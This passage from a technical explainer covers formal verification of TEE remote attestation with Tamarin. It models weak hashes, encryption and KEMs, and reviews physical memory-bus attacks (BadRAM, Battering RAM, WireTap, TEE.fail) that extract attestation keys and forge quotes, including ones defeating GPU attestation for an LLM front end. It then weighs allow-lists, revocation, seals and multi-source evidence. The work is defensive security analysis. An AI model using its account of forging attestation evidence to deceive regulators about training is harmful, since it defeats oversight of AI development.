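A middle option between these two approaches is to stay in the symbolic model but give the attacker some known weaknesses of real cryptography. Alexander Dax, one of the researchers who found the attack on SPDM, did this for three kinds of operation. *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (Dax, 2025) reports that Tamarin then rediscovered known attacks on real protocols and found new ones, all automatically.

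**Hash functions.** For some older functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, researchers have found ways to take two different beginnings and compute endings that make the hashes match. An analyst could represent this with an equation like the following (a simplified illustration, not Dax's notation):

```
h(<x, end1(x, y)>) = h(<y, end2(x, y)>)
```

An attacker who could find collisions in the hash function could write a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, and submit the harmless one for review. After the reviewers published its hash as a reference value, the attacker could run the harmful program and still pass attestation, because the measurement would be correct, the quote genuine and the nonce fresh.

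Dax arranged the possible weaknesses of hash functions in a hierarchy and extended Tamarin to search through the combinations. The results show the analyst how weak the hash function can be before the protocol fails.

Authenticated encryption hides a message and also reveals whether anyone has altered it. A symbolic model usually assumes that a ciphertext opens under only one key. With some common schemes, though, somebody who knows two keys can construct one ciphertext that opens correctly under both, with different contents. A supplier could then send a hospital and a regulator the same encrypted test report, and each would read a different score. They couldn't detect this by comparing ciphertexts. Dax's case studies cover whether recipients agree on a message's contents, as well as secrecy, authentication and accountability.

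The Tamarin model of AMD's SEV-SNP already included another known weakness, which appears when a sender uses the same key and counter value twice.

A key encapsulation mechanism lets a sender use a recipient's public key to produce a ciphertext and a secret key. The recipient recovers the same secret key from the ciphertext. ML-KEM, the newer key exchange that the existing ProVerif proofs for TLS don't cover, is one such mechanism.

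A simple symbolic model might tie each secret key to one ciphertext and one recipient. Some mechanisms don't guarantee this, which makes a "re-encapsulation" attack possible. Suppose a sender establishes a secret key with A, and the attacker holds A's private key. The attacker recovers the secret key and produces a new ciphertext from which B derives the same secret key. The sender now shares a key with B but believes the other party is A. The attack on the TPM standard worked in much the same way.

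Dax defines properties that describe how firmly the secret key is tied to the ciphertext and the recipient's public key, and builds matching Tamarin models. The case studies include a post-quantum version of SPDM and a key exchange based on Kyber, the predecessor of ML-KEM. This work matters for AI hardware because SPDM 1.4 introduces post-quantum key exchange.

Refined symbolic models are closer to real cryptography, but an analyst can give Tamarin equations only for weaknesses that somebody has already described.

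### If the cryptography breaks

If someone found an efficient way to forge signatures in a scheme that attestation keys use, the proofs that rely on that scheme would lose their value, even though they contained no mistakes.

Tamarin's `signing` theory has one equation, which would stay the same if a real signature scheme were broken. All the lemmas about the small protocol would still be true, but they would no longer describe any device that uses the broken scheme. A computational proof would also remain correct, but its limit of *N* · *F* would become too large to be reassuring.

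Analysts can prepare for such a discovery by testing which properties would still hold after it. They can reasonably approximate a broken signature scheme with the reveal rule from the small protocol, because an attacker who can forge any signature is about as dangerous as one who has the key. Sardar's model of attested TLS includes switches for weakening individual cryptographic operations, so analysts can see which goals depend on which operation. If a system signs its evidence with two unrelated schemes and its verifier requires both signatures, it would withstand the failure of either scheme.

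As with a leaked key, a later break of the signature scheme gives the hospital no reason to doubt a quote it has already accepted. But an attacker who recorded the hospital's encrypted notes could read them years later if the key exchange turned out to be weak.

Evidence about training is more exposed to forgery than a quote that the verifier checks at once, because a regulator may first examine a PAL\*M quote long after the supplier produced it. If forging has become possible in the meantime, a valid signature no longer shows that the quote is old and genuine, since the supplier could have forged it recently. To guard against this, the regulator would need to have received the quote, or at least a hash of it, while the signature scheme was still sound.

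## Stolen attestation keys: physical attacks on the hardware the proofs trust

An attacker who extracts an attestation key from the hardware can forge quotes without breaking any cryptography. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a recent Intel server can extract the key with less than $1,000 of equipment. They used the key to sign quotes for software running without any protection, and the quotes passed verification.

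### Four attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits in modules plugged into the motherboard. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it there, because anybody who can open the server can reach the modules. Since late 2024, researchers have published four attacks that get around this encryption:

| Attack | Processors affected | Physical access and reported cost | What the researchers obtained |
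|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | False attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD processors with SEV-SNP | A device between a module and the motherboard, under €50 | Access to protected memory, for reading and writing |
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | A device between a module and the motherboard, under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
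| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | A device between a module and the motherboard, under $1,000 | A key that certifies Intel attestation keys; forged SGX and TDX quotes; keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The costs are the researchers' own figures. The source for the Xeon generations is Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), and the source for the EPYC generations is Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* (2024).

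In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) got a genuine AMD chip to sign a false attestation report with its own key, without exposing the key. They could also put backdoors into any SEV-protected virtual machine, according to their website, as quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and noted that an administrator might not need physical access with some non-compliant memory modules. AMD's processors now check for this kind of tampering at startup, as Intel's TDX already did.

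Some of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which KU Leuven reports still works after these software fixes. Intel (2025) says both Battering RAM and WireTap can expose SGX attestation keys. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that such a key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to the faster memory in newer servers. They note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has. Estimates of the time required range from three minutes (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025) to about 15 (the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*).

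Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that an Intel server uses to certify its attestation keys. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The server had the status "UpToDate", Intel's best. According to the forum post, one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate".

On AMD's Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. A customer's secrets can therefore leak even when the quote is genuine. In the hospital's case, the leaked secret could be the private key that decrypts its notes.

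### Why the encryption is weak

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both WireTap's successor and Battering RAM to the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and nothing in the ciphertext shows whether it is the latest version.

Intel's original SGX, made for ordinary PCs, didn't have this weakness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare five designs by whether their memory encryption hides data, detects changes, and detects when someone has put back old data. Only the original SGX does all three. TDX does the first two, while SEV-SNP, the server version of SGX and Arm's equivalent only hide data. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte,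 and a large language model needs far more than 512 megabytes.

The Tamarin model of SEV-SNP assumes that only the guest and the firmware can change the guest's memory. If it assumed only the protection that memory encryption provides, the attacker could replace a memory fact with an earlier one.

### What a forged quote does to GPU evidence

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without taking a key from a GPU. The researchers forged the processor's quote and presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own. They tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX, including a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection, so a hospital that checked both the quote and the NVIDIA evidence would have sent its notes to an unprotected machine.

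The GPU's evidence shows that a GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. Software in the virtual machine has to connect that GPU to the hospital's session, and the hospital's only evidence that this software is running is the processor's quote. Kostal's draft for the IETF requires the verifier to establish that the virtual machine and the GPU belong together, but if that proof also depends on the processor's quote, it fails when the quote does.

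### New attacks and fixes in 2026

A physical barrier around the server would not stop every theft. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) that extracts the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with the seed can presumably compute the key for any firmware version, including future ones, in which case no update would make that chip trustworthy again. Fabricked, the attack on the network inside AMD's processors, also forged reports, but AMD could issue firmware updates against it.

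Nobody has fixed the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption engine of existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Newer Xeons have an optional mode that detects changes to memory, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode helps little against an attacker who only reads memory. TEE.fail defeated TDX even though TDX can already detect changed data.

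### The vendors' threat model and the owner as attacker

Intel and AMD place physical attacks outside their threat models and don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it has assigned no CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD plans none for TEE.fail either. Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to understand how well its owner protects it physically.

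AMD doesn't apply its exclusion of physical attacks strictly. It fixed BadRAM, and in December 2025 it released firmware against another attack that requires physical access, though it stated in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside the threat model. AMD may therefore still fix an excluded flaw, but flaws that firmware can't repair remain.

The vendors' position is reasonable for the hospital if it rents from a large cloud provider and trusts that provider to guard its data centers. The TEE then protects the notes from a dishonest administrator working remotely or an intruder who controls the hypervisor. Physical tampering by a technician is a smaller risk, and the provider has its own reasons to prevent it.

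Attestation standards start from a different attacker. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an attacker at the attested machine who may physically control it and be able to extract its keys. The document is an unfinished personal draft, but this is the attacker that matters when the machine's owner is being examined.

Suppose a regulator wants quotes from an AI company's data centre to show which data went into a model. The company owns the servers, controls their operating systems and employs the guards. It can move a server to a workshop for a month and can easily afford $1,000. With one key it could sign a false training history of the kind PAL\*M is meant to prevent. If the regulator accepts quotes from any genuine processor, the company can take the key from a server it buys separately and leave its data centre untouched.

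A state that has signed a treaty limiting AI could do the same with more resources. If the chip's manufacturer is in its territory, the state might also be able to demand keys or false certificates from the manufacturer, and no barrier around the servers would prevent that.

Some blockchain networks already depend on TEEs run by untrusted owners, since anyone whose machine passes attestation can join. Chuang and colleagues tested two such systems. On BuilderNet, a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early, without being detected. In Secret, all participating machines share one master key, so the researchers could expose the whole network's private data by breaking into one machine's enclave, without forging a quote.

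### One stolen key in the small protocol

The small nonce-and-signature protocol shows how far the damage from one stolen key extends. Its rule `Reveal_ak` can give the attacker any number of attestation keys, so the analyst first limits the attacker to one:

```
restriction One_theft:
  "All D E #i #j. Reveal(D) @i & Reveal(E) @j ==> #i = #j"
```

A restriction can exclude attacks but can't add any, because every trace that satisfies it is also a trace of the full model. A thief with a single key can carry out any attack that Tamarin finds here.

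In the original protocol, the fact `Waiting($D, ~n)` records which device the verifier expects before the answer arrives. Many real verifiers check only that a quote's certificates lead to the manufacturer. They correspond to these rules:

```
rule Challenge_any:
  [ Fr(~n) ]
  -->
  [ WaitingAny(~n), Out(~n) ]

rule Accept_any:
  [ WaitingAny(~n), !Pk(E, pkE), In(<m, sig>) ]
  --[ Eq(verify(sig, <~n, m>, pkE), true),
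      Commit(E, ~n, m) ]->
  [ ]
```

Suppose the hospital wants to reach server A, and the attacker has stolen the key of server B, which may be anywhere in the world. The attacker intercepts the hospital's nonce and uses B's key to sign it together with the approved measurement. `Accept_any` fires with B in place of `E`, although neither server has signed anything. The original `Accept` would not fire because the signature doesn't verify under A's key.

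| What the hospital would like to conclude when it accepts | It accepts any genuine device | It names A |
|---|---|---|
| A signed this nonce and measurement | fails, even without a theft | holds |
| Some genuine device signed them | fails | holds |
| Somebody made the signature after the challenge | holds | holds |
| No second answer to this challenge can succeed | holds | holds |
| The keys of devices other than B are secret | holds | holds |

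The first conclusion fails even if no key is stolen, because the attacker can relay the hospital's nonce to another genuine device and return that device's answer. The three conclusions that hold in both columns provide little assurance, since a thief with a key can produce a fresh answer to every challenge. If the attacker steals A's key instead of B's, naming A no longer helps, and the first two conclusions fail in both columns.

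Tamarin would still prove the lemma `agreement_unless_revealed` for both verifiers, because the device whose key matches the signature either signed or had its key revealed. For the verifier that names A, the exception covers only A's key. With the other verifier, the attacker chooses the device when it answers, and it will choose one whose key it has. If the manufacturer has sold a million devices, the hospital then depends on all million keys staying secret. An analyst can expose the difference by adding a label for the device the hospital meant to reach and stating the lemma about that device.

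The lemma does let a careless verifier limit the damage afterwards. If it has stored the certificates with each quote and later learns that B's key leaked, it can discard the quotes that depend on B and keep the rest. With Intel's hardware, it has to store the certificate of the server's certification key, because anyone who steals that key can create as many attestation keys as they like.

BadRAM needs no reveal rule because a genuine chip signs the false measurement. The chip leaves the same label, `Running(D, n, m)`, as it would for a true measurement, so all the agreement lemmas hold, even for a verifier that names the device. The small protocol can't represent the attack because it has no separate fact for the software a device is really running.

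### Lists of known machines

Operators' first remedy has been to identify the device. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain systems are introducing lists of approved processors, or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners can identify which certificates belong to their machines, so that customers know whose physical protection they are relying on.

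Tamarin can express all of these. An endorsement is another signature, by an organisation *O* over a device's public key, and the lemma gets an exception for when *O* is dishonest. Tamarin can't check whether *O* inspected the machine, or whether the machine has moved since.

A list from the hospital's cloud provider removes the danger to the hospital from keys stolen elsewhere. A list written by the company under examination doesn't help the regulator, because it shows only that the key belongs to a server in the company's data centre, where the company can extract it. A list helps the regulator only if someone independent controls who can open the servers.

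### Revocation

A manufacturer can revoke a certificate once it learns that the key has leaked. To model this, the analyst adds a rule that leaves the label `Revoked(D)` and a restriction that the verifier accepts nothing from *D* afterwards. Tamarin would still find the attack in which the thief uses the key before the revocation. The model should also include how the revocation list reaches the verifier, because an attacker who controls the network can withhold an update.

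No rule can ensure that a revocation follows a theft, because somebody has to notice the theft first. The server in the TEE.fail experiment kept its "UpToDate" status. A thief who signs only plausible measurements gives the manufacturer no obvious reason to suspect anything, and a company that has taken a key from its own server won't report it. The manufacturer could instead revoke every processor vulnerable to the attack, but that would cover nearly all the servers that run confidential computing.

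### Seals and inspections

The attacker can remove the equipment once it has the key, so an inspector who opens the server a week later may find nothing unusual. An inspection is more informative if the server has had a seal since before it reached its owner. The analyst can represent the seal with a linear fact `Sealed(D)`, which `Device_setup` produces, and replace `Reveal_ak` with a rule that breaks it:

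```
rule Steal_key:
  [ !Ak(D, ak), Sealed(D) ] --[ Reveal(D) ]-> [ Out(ak) ]

rule Inspect:
  [ Sealed(D) ] --[ Intact(D) ]-> [ Sealed(D) ]

lemma sealed_afterwards:
  "All D n m #i #k. Commit(D, n, m) @i & Intact(D) @k & i < k
     ==> (Ex #j. Running(D, n, m) @j & j < i)"
```

The model also needs a restriction that allows each device name to be set up only once. Otherwise, a second device with the same name would add a second seal. `Inspect` creates a loop, so the proof may need a helper lemma.

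The lemma should hold because the condition `i < k` places the inspection after the verifier accepts the quote. If the seal is still intact at the inspection, nobody had stolen the key when the verifier accepted. If the inspection comes first, the lemma is false, because the attacker can break the seal after the inspector leaves. A regulator examining last year's training can therefore collect the quotes first and inspect afterwards. The hospital can't wait for an inspection after every summary, so it would need continuous monitoring, such as a sensor that erases the key when somebody opens the case.

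The rule `Steal_key` contains the whole physical assumption, which is that nobody can get the key without breaking the seal, or replace the seal afterwards. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors violates this assumption. Maintenance is also a practical difficulty, because in a data centre with many thousands of servers, technicians would regularly break seals to replace failed memory modules. The regulator would have to witness each repair or stop relying on that server.

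### Evidence from more than one source

A verifier could demand that two components sign the same nonce and measurement with separate keys, for example the processor and a TPM. If either component's signature leaves the label `Running`, the exception in the lemma becomes:

```
  | (Ex #r #s. RevealCPU(D) @r & RevealTPM(D) @s
               & r < i & s < i)
```

The attacker now needs both keys, but only if both components independently measure the same software. A GPU that signs a description of its own firmware doesn't confirm what the processor is running, which is why genuine GPU evidence didn't prevent the TEE.fail attack. Two chips in the same server also have the same owner, who can physically attack both.

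In a related proposal, several verifiers, often run by the component vendors, each check part of the evidence. Sardar objects that the whole result is unreliable if any one of them fails, and that more organisations see identifying information about the machine. In the model, the exception would contain "or" where the formula above has "and", so each additional verifier would weaken the guarantee. The exception would keep the "and" if each verifier checked all of the evidence and the regulator required them to agree, but they would all still accept a quote signed with a stolen key.

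If the owner is the attacker, the second source has to be something the owner doesn't control. A regulator might install its own device to record network traffic or power use, and compare the records with the attested training run. Tamarin can represent the device's signed reports as messages, but it can't determine whether the recorded power use fits the claimed training run, because that takes statistical analysis, which the symbolic model doesn't cover.
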